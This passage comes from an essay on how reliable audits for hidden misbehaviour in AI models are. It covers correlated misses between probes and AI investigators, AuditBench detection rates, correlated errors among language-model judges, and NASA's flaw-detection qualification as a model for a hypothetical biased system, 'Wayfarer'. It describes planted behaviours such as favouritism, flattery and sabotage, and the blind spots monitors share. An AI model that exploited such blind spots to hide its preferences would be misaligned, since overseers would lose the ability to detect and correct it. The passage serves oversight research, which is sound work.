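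This is a good argument for white-box methods, if they work. Kaur imagines a procedure that succeeds on 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. One failure of that procedure is as informative as about 4,400 clean prompts in a test for a harm with a rate of 1 in 1,000. A probe or activation oracle with those error rates could replace a lot of questioning. But if the procedure succeeded on 85% of safe models instead of 10%, even five failures in a row would be weaker evidence than one failure of the original. Developers therefore need to test a white-box method on safe models before they can say how many prompts it can replace.

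### What a second method adds

An auditor who can't improve one method might add another and flag the model if either finds a problem. If each method misses half of all problems and their misses are independent, the pair will miss a quarter. If they miss the same problems, the pair will still miss half, so adding the second method doesn't increase sensitivity.

*Estimation of the sensitivity and specificity of two serum ELISAs*, a study of tests for a disease in sheep, gives the general formula. The share of cases that both tests miss is

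(1 − s₁)(1 − s₂) + c

where c is the covariance between the two tests' results on diseased animals. When both sensitivities are 50%, c is a quarter of the correlation. The next table assumes a 5% prior and a false-positive rate of 10% for each method, with independent false alarms.

| Correlation between misses | Problems both methods miss | Probability of a problem after two clean results |
|---|---|---|
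| 0 (independent) | 25% | 1.6% |
| 0.5 | 37.5% | 2.4% |
| 1 (identical) | 50% | 3.1% |

One such method used alone would leave a 2.8% probability of a problem, so adding a second method that misses the same problems makes a clean result slightly *less* reassuring. The second method catches no additional problems but raises false alarms on some of the sound models that the first cleared, so sound models make up a smaller share of those that pass both.

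Correlation between failures matters even more with more layers of safeguards. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, imagine ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time. All ten fail together once in ten billion cases if the failures are independent, but once in ten if they always coincide.

AuditBench offers a small example with real data. The chat-only agent found the concern for animal welfare in 94% of runs and the deference in 27%, while the agent with Petri's summaries found them in 58% and 64%. Both agents averaged about 60% across the two behaviours. If runs on the same behaviour are independent, two chat-only runs would raise the average to about 73%, while one run from each agent would raise it to about 85%. Two runs with Petri's summaries would also reach 85%, because that agent's misses were spread more evenly across the two behaviours. The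 gain from mixing methods may be smaller elsewhere, since Sheshadri and colleagues chose these behaviours to illustrate a contrast.

Methods that rely on language models may have similar blind spots. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked ten language-model judges which of two responses was better. The errors of any two judges had an average correlation of 0.21, so the ten provided about as much information as 3.5 independent judges. Three leading models from different companies were each 91 to 93% accurate, but they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. Adding five weaker open models to six leading ones raised the equivalent number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. Neither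 study involved audits, but an auditor who gets clean results from three AI investigators should not assume that the results are independent.

This advice conflicts somewhat with the search for convergent evidence. Engineers want a probe and an activation oracle to agree about which copies of Wayfarer are biased, since agreement suggests that both measure favouritism. But if the two agree on every copy, they also miss the same biased copies. As *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis* explains, when two tests' results are positively correlated, the second test is less sensitive on the cases that the first missed.

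Engineers can run both methods on the same planted cases and report how many of the first method's misses the second one catches. Separate studies of each method can't provide that figure. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* notes that researchers who have only separate studies often assume the methods' errors are independent, and calls this a strong assumption.

### How NASA qualifies an inspection

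Engineers who inspect spacecraft for cracks have a similar problem, because they can't cut open the part that will fly. *Guidebook for Limited Sample Probability of Detection (LS-POD) Demonstration* (Koshti, Parker and colleagues, 2021) describes NASA's requirement for metal parts whose fracture could be catastrophic on a crewed spacecraft. An inspection must be shown, with 95% confidence, to have at least a 90% probability of detecting a flaw of a specified size. In one approved test, the inspector examines at least 29 specimens with flaws of that size. The 29 comes from the same arithmetic as before, since 0.9²⁹ is about 4.7%.

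The test qualifies a method together with a particular inspector, much as Anthropic's result applied to an agent and a researcher working together. The test must also include specimens without flaws, to measure false calls. NASA sets no general maximum for false calls, but the examples in the guidebook use a limit of 1%, with 95% confidence.

NASA learned some of this from earlier mistakes. Prosser (2023) reports that a 1970s study behind NASA's standard flaw sizes included no specimens without flaws, so it could not estimate the rate of false calls. NASA describes the origin of the first flaw sizes as partly anecdotal. It has since updated the standard that the guidebook discusses, and the current edition is *Nondestructive Evaluation Requirements for Fracture Critical Metallic Components* (2023).

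By this standard, AuditBench's 14 behaviours would be too few even if an investigator found them all. Wayfarer's engineers would need at least 29 different planted problems and a set of sound copies. They might need fewer problems if the method returned a score. The guidebook proposes a test with as few as ten flaws for instruments whose signal grows with the size of the flaw, but the test depends on assumptions about how the signals are distributed. The engineers would have to check that a probe's score rises with the strength of the favouritism in the same way.

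Two parts of NASA's approach are harder to copy. Engineers can specify the size of crack an inspection must detect, but there is no common scale for favouritism, flattery and sabotage. NASA's specimens also contain artificial flaws, and the guidebook describes a *transfer function* that relates the signals from these flaws to the signals from natural ones. Researchers have no such function for planted behaviours, and the training recipe alone can greatly change how easily a tool detects them.

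After a clean inspection, NASA's engineers still assume that a part contains a crack of a specified initial size, and they calculate whether the part can tolerate it. The equivalent for Wayfarer would be to assume that it has a preference just weak enough for the audit to miss, and to work out how much harm that preference could do before monitoring caught it.
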